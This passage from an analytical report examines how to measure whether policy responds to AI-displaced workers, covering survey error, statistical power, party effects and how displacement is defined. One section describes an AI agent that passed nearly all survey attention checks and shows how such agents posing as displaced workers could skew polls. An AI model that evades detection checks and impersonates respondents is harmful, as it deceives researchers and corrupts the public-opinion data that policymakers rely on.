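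Bhatti and Erikson then repeated the analysis with the Annenberg election surveys of 2000 and 2004, which had 155,000 respondents, compared with 9,253 in the original. Reliability rose to 0.70, 0.88 and 0.95 for the low-, middle- and high-income groups. The slope was 3.72 for high-income constituents and 1.02 for low-income ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also divided each state's respondents into equal thirds and corrected for the remaining noise. The low-income slope went from about half of the high-income slope to about three quarters, but the middle-income slope went to −0.95, which is not a credible estimate.

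More data made the answer less certain, more than doubling the standard errors, because the three groups agreed more than the original, smaller survey had suggested. Their opinions correlated at only about 0.3 in that survey but at 0.64 to 0.86 in the larger one. Noise had hidden the agreement, much as it would in the invented example, where the polls would show a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.94.

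Exit polls from 2004, with about 1,350 voters per state, gave yet another pattern. Low-income voters had the largest slope and high-income voters had a slightly negative one, which Bhatti and Erikson thought did not seem right. They could not confirm unequal representation, but they did not refute it either, and a gap between 3.72 and 1.02 does not suggest equality.

They also found a problem with how Bartels weighted opinion by group size. He scored ideology from −1 to 1, and when they scored the same answers from 1 to 7, the three slopes came out nearly equal, at 0.50, 0.43 and 0.50. Multiplying a group's opinion by its share of the population mixes the two in a way that depends on where the scale puts its zero. Adding the groups' shares to the regression as separate variables fixes this and restores the original pattern. The share of displaced workers will change from year to year, so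 anyone weighting their opinions by it would need the same fix.

In the original survey, rich and poor had almost identical average scores on the liberal-conservative scale, so Bhatti and Erikson recommended looking at specific policies instead. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer did that with 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 in *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and that party mattered more than income when senators had to take sides. Specific questions are probably also better for displaced workers, because a laid-off clerk can call herself a conservative and still want longer unemployment benefits.

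### Gilens's correction and how much depends on it

Without correcting for correlated error, Gilens and Page got slopes of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent in their joint regression, and they called both implausible.

To estimate the correlated error, Gilens found 161 sets of questions on which pollsters had asked about much the same proposal two or more times in a year, in different words. Loaded wording distorts the answers of poor and affluent people together, so their support on the same version of a question will look more alike than it should. Poor people's support on one version and affluent people's support on another do not share that distortion. Gilens took the difference between the same-version and cross-version covariances (a covariance is a correlation before rescaling) as the correlated error. It was 19 percent of the covariance for the 10th and 90th income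 percentiles, 17 percent for the 50th and 90th, and 14 percent for the 10th and 50th. Removing the 17 percent lowered the correlation between the middle and the affluent to 0.78 and produced the near-zero slope for average citizens.

Enns argues that these percentages are too high. Some of the differences between versions are real differences of opinion. For example, one pair of questions asked whether companies that violate people's privacy should face criminal charges, and whether they should face penalties that could put them out of business. Support for the penalties was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group. This looks more like people distinguishing between two punishments than like survey error. Opinion can also shift in all groups at once because of news between two polls.

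He adds that sampling error could account for around a fifth of what Gilens measured, and possibly as much as 79 percent. That argument seems weaker, because independent sampling errors are as likely to lower a covariance as to raise it. They make Gilens's percentages imprecise, but not necessarily too high.

Since nobody knows the right percentages, Enns tried every whole-number combination from 1 percent up to just below Gilens's figures, which makes 18 × 16 × 13 = 3,744 variants. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a positive and statistically significant slope. In another 44 percent, a significant slope was negative. So 56 percent of the variants either change Gilens's conclusion or produce a result he considers implausible.

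Many of the variants apply almost no correction, and an uncorrected regression was already known to give implausible answers, so the 56 percent is not the probability that Gilens is wrong. Only the 12 percent are evidence that poorer groups have influence. But the exercise does show that the near-zero slope depends on a correction close to the one Gilens happened to choose.

A second test is more damaging. Enns used Gilens's own estimates of how reliable his measures were to correct for random noise, first alone and then together with the correlated error.

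| Correction applied to Gilens and Page's model | Average citizens | Affluent | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated error only (the published result) | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Random noise only | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

Correcting for noise alone makes average citizens look powerful and the affluent irrelevant. Enns admits that this compares two different kinds of error, so the second row is not a better estimate than the first. The third row should be the best estimate because it accounts for both kinds of error, but its result is absurd.

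Correlated error must be part of each group's variance as well as the covariance between the groups, but Gilens's correction removes it only from the covariance. Removing noise from the variances too raises the correlation again. With a reliability of 0.82, which Gilens reports for the public as a whole, a correlation of 0.78 becomes 0.95, and the regression returns to where it was before the correction. The slope for interest groups changes far less from row to row.

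### Fewer answers, and some from machines

Survey estimates of what a group wants assume that the people who answer are typical of the group. Pew Research Center's telephone polls had a response rate of 36 percent in 1997 and 6 percent in 2018. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who answer think like the people who don't. Pollsters can weight for differences in age, education and region, but they can't easily weight for whether someone has given up on politics. Workers in automatable occupations are less likely to vote or to feel close to a party, and people who avoid politics probably avoid pollsters too. A survey of displaced workers would then mostly reach those who are still politically engaged. Politicians are more likely to respond to those people, so the estimate of β for the whole group would be too high.

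Online panels get around low response rates by paying volunteers, which gives people a reason to have software fill in the forms. In a 2025 article, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he built to take online surveys. It passed 99.8 percent of the standard attention checks, the trick questions panels use to catch careless or automated respondents.

AI agents that answer polls can distort the results for a small group more than the results for the public. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 respondents in a panel are AI agents. At 3 percent of the sample, they would hardly change the figures for the public. But panels often pay more for people who are hard to find, so half of the agents might claim to be displaced workers. If the panel also includes 20 real displaced workers, 70 percent of whom favour a proposal, and the 15 agents split evenly, the poll will show 61 percent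 support among displaced workers.

AI agents posing as displaced workers in surveys could distort the results more if they answer as a typical person would than if they answer at random. As the agents multiplied, displaced workers' measured opinions would drift towards everyone else's, and the measured correlation between the two groups would rise even if nobody's views had changed. Recruiting people by post or from unemployment-benefit records would make this fraud much harder, but it costs more.

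### What a model can repair

Pollsters' standard method for estimating opinion in small groups is multilevel regression with poststratification. A model uses everybody's answers to predict support for a proposal from characteristics such as age, education, occupation and state. The researcher then adds up the predictions for each type of person, weighted by the number of such people in the population. This works well for a sample with too many graduates, or for a state with few respondents. Research on representation often needs estimates for small groups in small places. For example, in *Racial Disparities in Responsiveness at the Congressional District Level*, Rivera-Burgos (2020) examines whether White Americans are better represented than Black and Latino Americans, even after accounting for party and income.

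Displaced workers are a harder case, partly because the population counts may not exist. A census records ages and occupations but not whether people lost their last job to software. The model also can't make up for displaced workers who never answer, remove answers from AI agents, or correct for a loaded question.

The other difficulty is how the model handles small numbers. It mixes a group's own answers with the prediction from similar people:

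Estimate = w × own answers + (1 − w) × prediction, where w = n / (n + k)

k is large when individuals' answers vary a lot and the group usually stays close to the prediction. In the invented example k is about 54, so 20 respondents get a weight of 20/(20 + 54), or 0.27. If 14 of the 20 workers favour a proposal and the model predicts 50 percent from similar people who still have jobs, the estimate is 55 percent. That is sensible in ordinary times, since 14 out of 20 could easily be chance. But losing a job to software might change what people want, and a model fitted to years when displaced workers wanted the same things as everyone else would treat much of that change as noise.

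If k is right, the mixing removes the bias in the joint regression, and the two slopes are equal on average, as they should be. But the workers' estimated opinions now consist mostly of other people's opinions. This raises their correlation with everyone else's opinions to 0.98 and the variance inflation factor to about 29, so a standard error that would be 0.10 if the two groups' opinions were uncorrelated becomes 0.54.

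## Telling a decline from noise and from other changes

Larger polls would undo much of the damage from survey error, but they would not increase the number of proposals. The precision of β depends on that number because β describes how outcomes vary across proposals, and a legislature considers only a limited number of contested questions each year.

*Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) compared about 3.7 million opinions from 520,000 Americans with the outcomes of 134 proposals before Congress, mostly between 2006 and 2022. Under Democratic presidents, Black Americans got the outcome they wanted 3.9 percentage points more often than white Americans. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, despite the millions of opinions, because the study covered only 134 outcomes.

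### How many proposals a test needs

Detecting a change takes far more proposals than measuring a level. Gilens's data can be used to get a rough idea of how many, although the arithmetic here is neither his nor Enns's. Gilens had 723 contested proposals from 22 years, about 33 a year, and found a slope of 0.46 for the affluent. Enns gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.65 for that slope, which implies a standard error of about 0.097.

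Suppose an analyst estimates the slope in one four-year window and again in the next. Each window holds about 131 contested proposals, and a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of proposals, so:

Standard error of one window's slope = 0.097 × √(723 / 131) = 0.23

Standard error of the difference = √(0.23² + 0.23²) = 0.32

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.63. The analyst would therefore detect a total collapse, from 0.46 to zero, only if chance exaggerated the fall by 0.17 or more, which happens about 30 percent of the time. This probability is the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a real change of a given size.

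| Length of each window | Contested proposals per window | Chance of detecting a total collapse | Chance of detecting a fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 131 | 30% | 11% |
| 8 years | 263 | 52% | 17% |
| 15 years | 493 | 79% | 28% |
| 22 years | 723 | 92% | 39% |

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which here requires about 500 contested proposals in each window, or 15 years' worth. Detecting the collapse of a slope of 0.46 therefore takes about 1,000 proposals in total, four times the roughly 250 needed to show that a single slope of that size is above zero. With all of Gilens's 22 years as the baseline, the later window could shrink only to about 12 years.

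Low power also exaggerates the declines that the test does detect. With four-year windows, an estimated fall is significant only if it is at least 0.63, which is more than the 0.55 that would be lost if policy stopped responding entirely. The slope might appear to go from 0.55 to −0.08, and newspapers could report that policy had turned against displaced workers when it had only stopped responding to them.

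These figures are probably optimistic. Simpson's paradox inflated the 0.46, and Enns's corrected slope for the affluent is 0.31, with a slightly larger standard error. With that slope, the chance of detecting a total collapse in responsiveness between four-year windows is about 14 percent, and reaching 80 percent power would take about 1,300 proposals per window, or 40 years. Noise in measuring a small group's opinions would flatten the slope further. The survey Markarian and colleagues used has far better opinion data but only about eight proposals a year, so collecting 500 would take more than 60 years. State legislatures could supply more proposals.

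### Waiting for outcomes, and testing every year

Gilens allowed four years for each proposal to become law, so the outcomes of the last proposals in a period aren't final until four years after it ends. If Congress stopped responding to displaced workers at the start of 2030, an analyst comparing 2015–2029 with 2030–2044 would not have the last outcomes until the end of 2048, when a clerk laid off at 45 in 2030 would be 63.

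The wait also makes the change harder to date. A proposal that pollsters asked about in 2027 could pass as late as 2031, so its outcome depends partly on a Congress that has stopped responding. The same is true of all the proposals from 2026 to 2029, which lowers the "before" slope and makes the fall look smaller. The analyst could shorten the wait by allowing two years instead of four, since most of the changes that occurred in Gilens's data came within two years, but this would count proposals that took longer to pass as failures.

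Nobody running a tracker would wait until 2048 to look at the figures. Each test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chances add up. Over ten independent yearly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Some of those alarms would be false rises. The chance of at least one false fall is about 22 percent. Yearly tests of four-year windows wouldn't be independent, because neighbouring windows share most of their proposals. False alarms would be rarer, but each would tend to last several years, which would make it more convincing. Testing more groups or subjects makes false alarms more likely. With five occupations and four policy areas, there are 20 tests in a single year, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent.

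The standard way to limit false alarms from yearly testing is to use a stricter threshold. Testing at the 0.5 percent level each year keeps the chance of a false alarm over ten years at about 5 percent. But it also cuts the chance of detecting a total collapse between four-year windows from 30 percent to 8 percent, and raises the number of proposals needed for 80 percent power from about 500 per window to about 860.

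### A change of party

A real fall in responsiveness may have nothing to do with automation. The most likely alternative cause is an election. Rhodes and Schaffner (2017), in *Testing Models of Unequal Representation*, found that richer Americans were represented much better than poorer ones if their member of Congress was a Republican, but no better, and possibly worse, if the member was a Democrat.

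Lax, Phillips and Zelizer found that, in the 49 Senate votes they studied, the poor got what they wanted more often from Democrats. The rich got what they wanted more often from Republicans, but only when Republican constituents agreed with the rich. They think this is because senators follow their own party's supporters, and Republican supporters are better off on average. Elkjær and Klitgaard, however, cite work on American state parties in which Democratic platforms followed high-income opinion most closely, while Republican platforms followed middle- and high-income opinion about equally.

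Markarian and colleagues found large swings in how often people get the outcome they want, which they call responsiveness and this report calls congruence. Averaged over the whole period, racial gaps were small. But Black Americans got their way 56.5 percent of the time when Democrats controlled the Senate and 40 percent when Republicans did. The yearly gaps between racial groups almost always reversed when the presidency changed party. Adjusting for income, education, age and ideology made little difference, while adjusting for which party people supported shrank the gaps considerably.

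Displaced workers who mostly supported one party would probably see similar swings. A tracker that started under a friendly government and reported under a hostile one would show a steep fall, even if neither party had changed its attitude to people who lose their jobs. The analyst could wait to see whether the fall reversed when the friendly party returned, or compare Republican years only with other Republican years. The second option leaves fewer proposals to compare, so the chance of detecting a total collapse drops back to 30 percent, from 52 percent with eight-year windows containing one term of each party.

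Changes of government are also much rarer than proposals. In his podcast interview with Markarian, *Which groups win policy under each party?* (2026), Matt Grossmann pointed out that the evidence on Republican control comes from perhaps one and a half administrations, and that splitting a hundred-odd proposals by party leaves half as many on each side. The same party held the presidency and the Senate for 16 of the 19 years of votes in the study, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Markarian and colleagues think it was mainly the Senate.

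The same interview includes an unsettled dispute about whether the influence of the affluent has changed over time. Gilens found that the affluent got their way more often in data that end in the early 2000s. In newer data, Markarian and colleagues find that people earning over $150,000 do not get their way much more often overall, though they do better under Republicans. Markarian suspects that the Democratic Party has changed since Bill Clinton's presidency, but says he can't be sure. The two projects also used different lists of proposals and different methods, which could explain part of the apparent change. Joining an old dataset to a new one to lengthen a baseline for displaced workers would raise the same doubt.

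### Deadlock, and a fall for everyone

Legislative deadlock can lower β for every group. In the earlier example, a legislature passed half as many laws of every kind, and β in the straight-line regression halved from 0.40 to 0.20. In a logistic regression like Gilens's, which works with odds, the same deadlock lowers the slope by only roughly a sixth, from about 0.43 to 0.36, so the size of the reported decline depends on the model. Deadlock also makes the logistic slope less precise, because fewer proposals are adopted. If the average chance of adoption falls from 30 to 15 percent, the analyst needs about 65 percent more proposals for the same precision.

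Gilens thinks that deadlock can raise responsiveness, because each party blocks the other's most controversial ideas. Yglesias, in *Holding Politicians Accountable*, accepts this but calls deadlock a poor way to get a well-governed country, since voters can't tell whom to blame. Suppose deadlock in the invented legislature cuts the chance of adoption from 18 to 5 percent for proposals with 20 percent support and from 30 to 20 percent for those with 50 percent, but leaves it at 42 percent for those with 80 percent. β then rises from 0.40 to about 0.62 although fewer laws pass, and a rise like that could hide a loss of influence.

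By the same reasoning, responsiveness should fall when one party controls everything, and Gilens reports that it did. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 2 of 3)*, a 2012 post on the website Social Science Space, he writes that policy matched public preferences well in the early years of George W. Bush's presidency, when Congress was almost evenly divided. Rich and poor alike supported the Medicare drug benefit and the tax cuts. After Republicans won firmer control in the 2004 election, he says, responsiveness fell sharply, and neither affluent nor poor Americans had much influence in 2005 and 2006. He also reports that under Lyndon Johnson, when Democrats dominated, policy on the whole did not match the preferences of any income group, so he doesn't regard the pattern as a Republican failing.

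Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ignoring the little guy* reports, citing Gilens's research, that Congress also pays more attention to ordinary people when a presidential election is near. A tracker should therefore compare whole presidential terms, because comparing the two years before an election with the two years after it could show a fall that happens in every cycle. The sharp fall in 2005 and 2006 may be partly chance, because two years would supply only about 160 proposals, contested or not, at the rate of Gilens's main list.

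### Comparing the changes in two groups

The usual way to separate these explanations is to measure the same change in a second group that resembles the displaced workers but has kept its work. For laid-off clerks, that might be employed clerks of the same age, education, region and party. The analyst then subtracts one change from the other:

Relative change = (change in β for displaced workers) − (change in β for the comparison group)

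With the invented slopes in the first section's table, the relative change is −0.25 when β falls only for displaced workers. It is zero when β falls by the same amount for everyone, which suggests a general cause such as deadlock or a government that listens to nobody.

When a change of party causes the shift in responsiveness, the size of the measured shift depends partly on the comparison group. In Markarian and colleagues' data, Black Americans got their way 5.5 points more often than white Americans under Democratic Senates and 8.3 points less often under Republican ones, a swing of 13.8 points. The swing is 10.9 points when Black Republicans are compared only with white Republicans. Matching on party therefore removes about a fifth of the swing, perhaps because Black and white Republicans still want different things.

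Matching on party can also hide part of the effect of losing a job, because the loss could change which party someone supports. Markarian and colleagues warn of the same problem when adjusting for party in studies of race, since race helps determine which party people support. The analyst should instead match people on the party they supported before the job loss, which requires a survey that was already following them then.

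Deadlock can also create a relative change where there was none. If it halves every slope, displaced workers might go from 0.30 to 0.15 and the comparison group from 0.40 to 0.20. The relative change is then +0.05, as if the government had become more responsive to displaced workers. Comparing percentage falls avoids this. The method also assumes that the two slopes would have moved in parallel if nobody had lost a job. An analyst can check whether they did so in earlier years, but slopes this noisy would often pass the check even if they hadn't.

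Comparing displaced clerks with employed clerks fails if automation also reduces the influence of the employed ones, because they stop voting or their union collapses. Kulveit and colleagues predict a loss of influence for everyone who lives on wages or benefits, in which case the comparison would show no relative change. People who live on investments would be a better comparison group for testing that prediction, but they tend to vote differently from clerks, so party would again confound the comparison.

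The relative change is also less precise, because it depends on four estimated slopes instead of two. If their errors were independent, the chance of detecting a total collapse between four-year windows would drop from 30 to about 17 percent. The loss of precision is probably smaller in practice, because both groups' slopes come from the same proposals and outcomes, so much of the chance error cancels out. The most error cancels when the groups want the same things, but then the comparison can't show which group the government is following.

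Suppose displaced and employed clerks' support for proposals correlates at 0.94, and the government gives each group a weight of 0.20. In separate regressions, each group's slope includes some of the other's influence, so both slopes are 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.20, or about 0.39. If the government then stops responding to displaced clerks and changes nothing else, their slope drops to 0.94 × 0.20, or about 0.19, and the employed clerks' slope drops to 0.20. The displaced clerks' slope has fallen only about 0.01 more than the employed clerks'. An analyst would conclude that responsiveness had halved for both groups, although the government had stopped responding to only one.

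## Who counts as displaced

An analyst can compare displaced clerks with employed ones only if they can tell which clerks AI displaced. This is difficult, partly because people use "displaced" for four different groups. Exposed workers have occupations that consist largely of tasks AI or other automation can do, and most of them still have their jobs. Displaced workers have lost a job, or a line of work, to automation. A third group was never hired, because an employer used AI instead of filling a post. Worried workers expect to lose their jobs, whether or not they are right.

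The groups differ greatly in size. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of nearly one in five American workers. In the Gallup survey they analysed, 14 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025 for any reason, including bankruptcies and factory moves. Employers have blamed AI for far fewer losses, as the trade magazine Human Resources Director reports in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). For people never hired, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict.

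The last column below assumes 270 million American adults, 60 percent of them in work.

| Group | Rough size | Expected number in a poll of 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers (AI could affect half or more of their tasks) | 30 million | 110 |
| Worried workers | 22 million | 80 |
| Displaced workers, from any cause, over three years | 7.4 million | 27 |
| Never hired (missing white-collar jobs, from any cause) | 1.5 million | 6 |
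| Job cuts that employers blamed on AI | 0.1 million | Fewer than 1 |

Most exposed and worried workers haven't lost work yet, and losing it may change what they want. Researchers may still use them as a substitute for displaced workers because they are much easier to poll.

### A translator, a graduate and a clerk

A freelance translator's rates might halve because clients now pay her only to correct a machine's draft. She is exposed to AI, but it's unclear whether she is displaced. She has as many clients as before but has lost half the income from her line of work. An analyst could set a threshold, such as a 50% fall in earnings, but any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would not count her even if her business closed, because its definition of a displaced worker excludes the self-employed.

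A graduate who can't find a first job hasn't lost a job, so she isn't displaced in the official sense either. It may be impossible to know whether she would have been hired without AI. Suppose a firm that used to hire ten trainees a year now hires six because AI does some of the work, and 400 people apply. Four of the 394 rejected applicants missed out because of AI, but nobody can say which four. A survey can find jobless graduates in fields exposed to AI, but many of them would have been jobless anyway, and the survey can't identify which ones.

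The clearest case of a displaced worker is a clerk who loses her job to software in 2024 and finds lower-paid work in a warehouse. The official survey would count her as displaced in January 2026 but not in January 2028, because it covers only the previous three calendar years. By January 2026, 66 percent of people displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years were working again, so a pollster who looked for displaced workers only among the unemployed would miss most of them. Among those who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

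The clerk's case also shows why exposed workers are a poor substitute for displaced ones in a tracker. A tracker that classified people by their current occupation would drop her from the exposed group when she moved to the warehouse, just when her views became most relevant.

### How researchers score exposure

The usual way to score an occupation starts with a list of its tasks. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks of hundreds of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores Bloom and Makridis use, had human experts and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. The occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that qualify. If 13 of a clerk's 20 tasks qualify, the score is 0.65.

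Another way to measure an occupation's exposure to AI is to use records of what people already do with it. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, uses estimates that Anthropic built from how people use its model Claude. These give automation, where the model completes a task with little human input, twice as much weight as collaboration between a person and the model. In a simplified version, if people hand two of an occupation's ten tasks to Claude and work with it on two more, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.3. Raters asked what AI could do might have given the same occupation 0.8.

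To score a county, Muro and colleagues weight each occupation by its local employment:

County's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the county's jobs × occupation's score)

A county with 30 percent of its jobs in occupations scoring 0.6 and the rest in occupations scoring 0.1 would get 0.25.

Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, used patents instead. For robots and AI separately, they compared the text of patents with official descriptions of British occupations and counted the patents that closely matched each occupation's tasks.

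All the methods rank office and professional work, such as programming, as more exposed than most manual work, but their estimates of how many people are exposed are much less consistent. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of nearly 20 percent. Muro and colleagues estimated that in the most exposed Democratic-voting counties, between 14 and 19 percent of workers are in occupations where AI can do the tasks and people already use it mainly to automate them. The national share would be lower.

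They also differ in what they count as exposure. A score based on time saved is just as high for a lawyer who takes on more clients as for one whose firm needs fewer lawyers. Scores based on use come closer to measuring replacement, but they reflect the habits of one AI company's customers and will change with those habits, so someone could become "exposed" from one year to the next without any change in their job.

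### AI exposure rises with income

Robots mostly replaced routine work, much of it done by people on middle incomes. Lábaj and colleagues found that exposure to robots in the UK was highest in the middle of the income distribution and fell steadily with education. Exposure to AI, by contrast, rose steadily with income and was highest among university graduates. Bloom and Makridis report the same relationship in the United States. Knotz (2025) reports in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* that well-educated people, long regarded as winners from new technology, increasingly feel at risk from it.

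The opinions of people at the 10th income percentile are therefore a bad stand-in for those of the people AI is likely to displace. A programmer and a marketing manager who live together both have jobs exposed to AI, and their joint income could well be near the 90th percentile. In Gilens's data, their opinions would help measure what the affluent want, but if they lost their jobs and had to live on a third as much, their opinions would help measure what the middle class wants. Support in both income groups could then change even if nobody had changed their mind.

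Income is still of some use, because exposure to AI rises with income only on average. Customer service representatives, for example, are highly exposed and usually not well paid.

González-Rostani's finding that exposed workers vote less may not carry over to AI, because it mostly concerns people in routine jobs. People exposed to AI tend to be better educated, and better-educated people are more likely to vote.

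Many of them also live in Democratic areas. According to Muro and colleagues, 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 held 75 percent of the 100 counties' population. They attribute this to where office jobs are, not to ideology. A county's vote doesn't show how its exposed workers voted. Bloom and Makridis found a small partisan difference in data on individuals. In late 2025, Democrats' occupations had an average exposure score of 0.459, compared with 0.433 for Republicans'. Most of that difference disappeared after Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education and industry.

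If displaced workers lean even slightly towards the Democrats, changes of party in Washington will affect how often they get what they want. These workers may also have some electoral weight, since Arizona and Georgia, both swing states in 2024, are among the 15 most exposed states.

### What exposed and worried people want

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce online in late 2018. They scored each person's job by how routine the occupation was and, separately, by how often the person did ten tasks that are hard to automate. They also asked roughly a third of the sample whether new technology would help or harm their job prospects. They asked everyone whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of technology at work, and whether it should raise taxes to pay for more unemployment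 benefits or social services.

Among respondents who were not asked about technology beforehand, 66 percent wanted technology adopted faster and fewer than 5 percent wanted it slowed. About 19 percent of those asked about their own prospects expected harm. But support for slowing technology was 28 points higher, on a 100-point scale, among the most worried respondents than among the least worried. Worry made no clear difference to support for benefits or social services, and if anything, worried people were slightly less in favour.

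Worried people may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure, so Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked a random part of the sample about technology before the policy questions, to get them thinking about it. Among people a statistical model had predicted to be pessimistic, this increased support for slowing technology but had no clear effect on support for benefits.

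The job score for routine work was unrelated to any policy preference. The score based on people's own tasks was related only to support for slowing technology, which was about 10 points higher at the highest possible score than at the lowest. An analyst who had used only the routine-work score would have concluded that exposed workers want the same policies as everyone else.

Workers exposed to AI may want less redistribution than other workers do. Lall's *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used existing surveys and new experiments in Western Europe and found that people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall attributes this to exposed workers expecting the gains in pay from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs.

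Other research on Europe has found different effects on party support. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries and a patent-based measure of exposure, and found that exposed workers were more likely to support radical-right parties. The measure may explain the difference, if patents are better at identifying jobs that AI can replace than jobs it makes more productive. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which also uses the European Social Survey, measures exposure and complementarity (how far AI helps people in an occupation) separately, and finds that both affected demand for redistribution and support for right-wing populists.

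Australians worried about job losses wanted more from government than worried Spaniards did. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,035 people. Those concerned that technology would replace jobs were more in favour of a basic income, taxes on technology companies, and education and training, but no more in favour of limits on working hours. Their concern was about jobs in general, while the Spaniards were worried about their own. The Spanish questions also mentioned higher taxes, which may have put people off.

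These findings all concern people who are exposed or worried, not people who have lost work to AI. Lall's explanation suggests that the two groups could want very different things. A lawyer who expects AI to bring in more clients has little reason to want higher taxes, but might well want better unemployment benefits after a layoff. While exposed workers agree with the affluent, their β could be high through coincidental representation, then drop when they lose their jobs and change their minds. β dropped in a similar way in the invented country of Alder, but there the affluent changed sides.

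### Are the differences large enough to track?

Worried workers in Spain differed from others mainly on technology. Suppose that a share s of all proposals concern AI, that worried workers' support for these is 28 points higher than everyone else's, and that the two groups agree exactly on the rest. If support varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 18 points, as in the earlier polling example, and the AI proposals are as popular as the others among everyone else, then:

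Correlation = 1 / √(1 + s × (1 − s) × 28² / 18²)

The groups' preferences correlate at 0.91 if one proposal in ten concerns AI, and at 0.99 if one in a hundred does. Researchers have struggled to separate the influence of middle-income people from that of affluent people in Gilens's data, where their preferences correlate at 0.94.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the 28-point gap is between the most and least worried people, not between the most worried and everyone else. Exposed workers differed by at most 10 points on technology, so they would be even harder to distinguish from the rest of the public.

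Using only the proposals about AI wouldn't solve this if the gap were the same size on all of them. The groups would then rank the proposals identically, and a regression could not separate the groups. Training would be a poor test because it was the most popular policy in every group that Churchill and colleagues studied. Proposals to slow or restrict AI are more promising, since most worried workers and most of the public could be on opposite sides.

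The Spanish data are also old. Muro and colleagues cite a February 2026 poll in which 48 percent of likely American voters viewed AI favourably and 46 percent unfavourably, and another recent survey in which supporters of both parties wanted regulation. If the rest of the public becomes as worried as exposed workers are, the gap between the two groups will shrink.

### Whether AI has displaced many people yet

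*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

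Google economists instead blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI may not have started the slowdown. Bloom and Makridis also cite Danish research that found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in their first two years.

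The white-collar figures are similarly ambiguous. Irwin and Brown report researchers' estimate that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the decline reflects workers who were never hired rather than layoffs, but they caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

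A gap that keeps widening for young people in exposed occupations is hard to explain by interest rates alone. But young people are hurt first when employers stop hiring for any reason, so the age pattern alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. If AI is responsible, most of the people it has harmed so far are probably graduates who haven't found a first job, and they don't appear in official displacement figures.

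### What the government records, and what two bills would add

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has run its displacement survey every two years since 1984, as an addition to a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask whether anyone aged 20 or over lost or left a job in the past three calendar years because a plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the position or shift was abolished. None of the questions mentions AI. Of those displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years, 44 percent gave the last reason. A clerk whose work went to software would probably choose it, but so would a manager who lost a job in an ordinary reorganisation.

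With 60,000 households, the survey probably reaches two or three thousand displaced workers, compared with about 27 in an ordinary poll. Interviewers ask them about earnings, benefits and health insurance, but not about party or policy, so the answers can't be used to estimate β.

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in December 2025 by Republican Jim Banks and co-sponsored by Democrat John Hickenlooper, would fill some of the gaps. It would add or improve questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the monthly household survey. The questions would cover which kinds of AI people use, how often, and which occupations it affects most, but the bill does not require any question about losing a job to AI.

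The bill would also require employers who must give notice of a mass layoff to say whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of job losses it caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* doubts that anyone can make such estimates reliably. The notices would also miss many people, because only 45 percent of workers displaced from long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 received written advance notice.

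The bill's most useful part for the clerk is a pilot project to publish statistics on moves between occupations, covering at least 15 of them. The statistics could show how many clerks end up in warehouses, though the Census Bureau could drop the project if it proved impractical.

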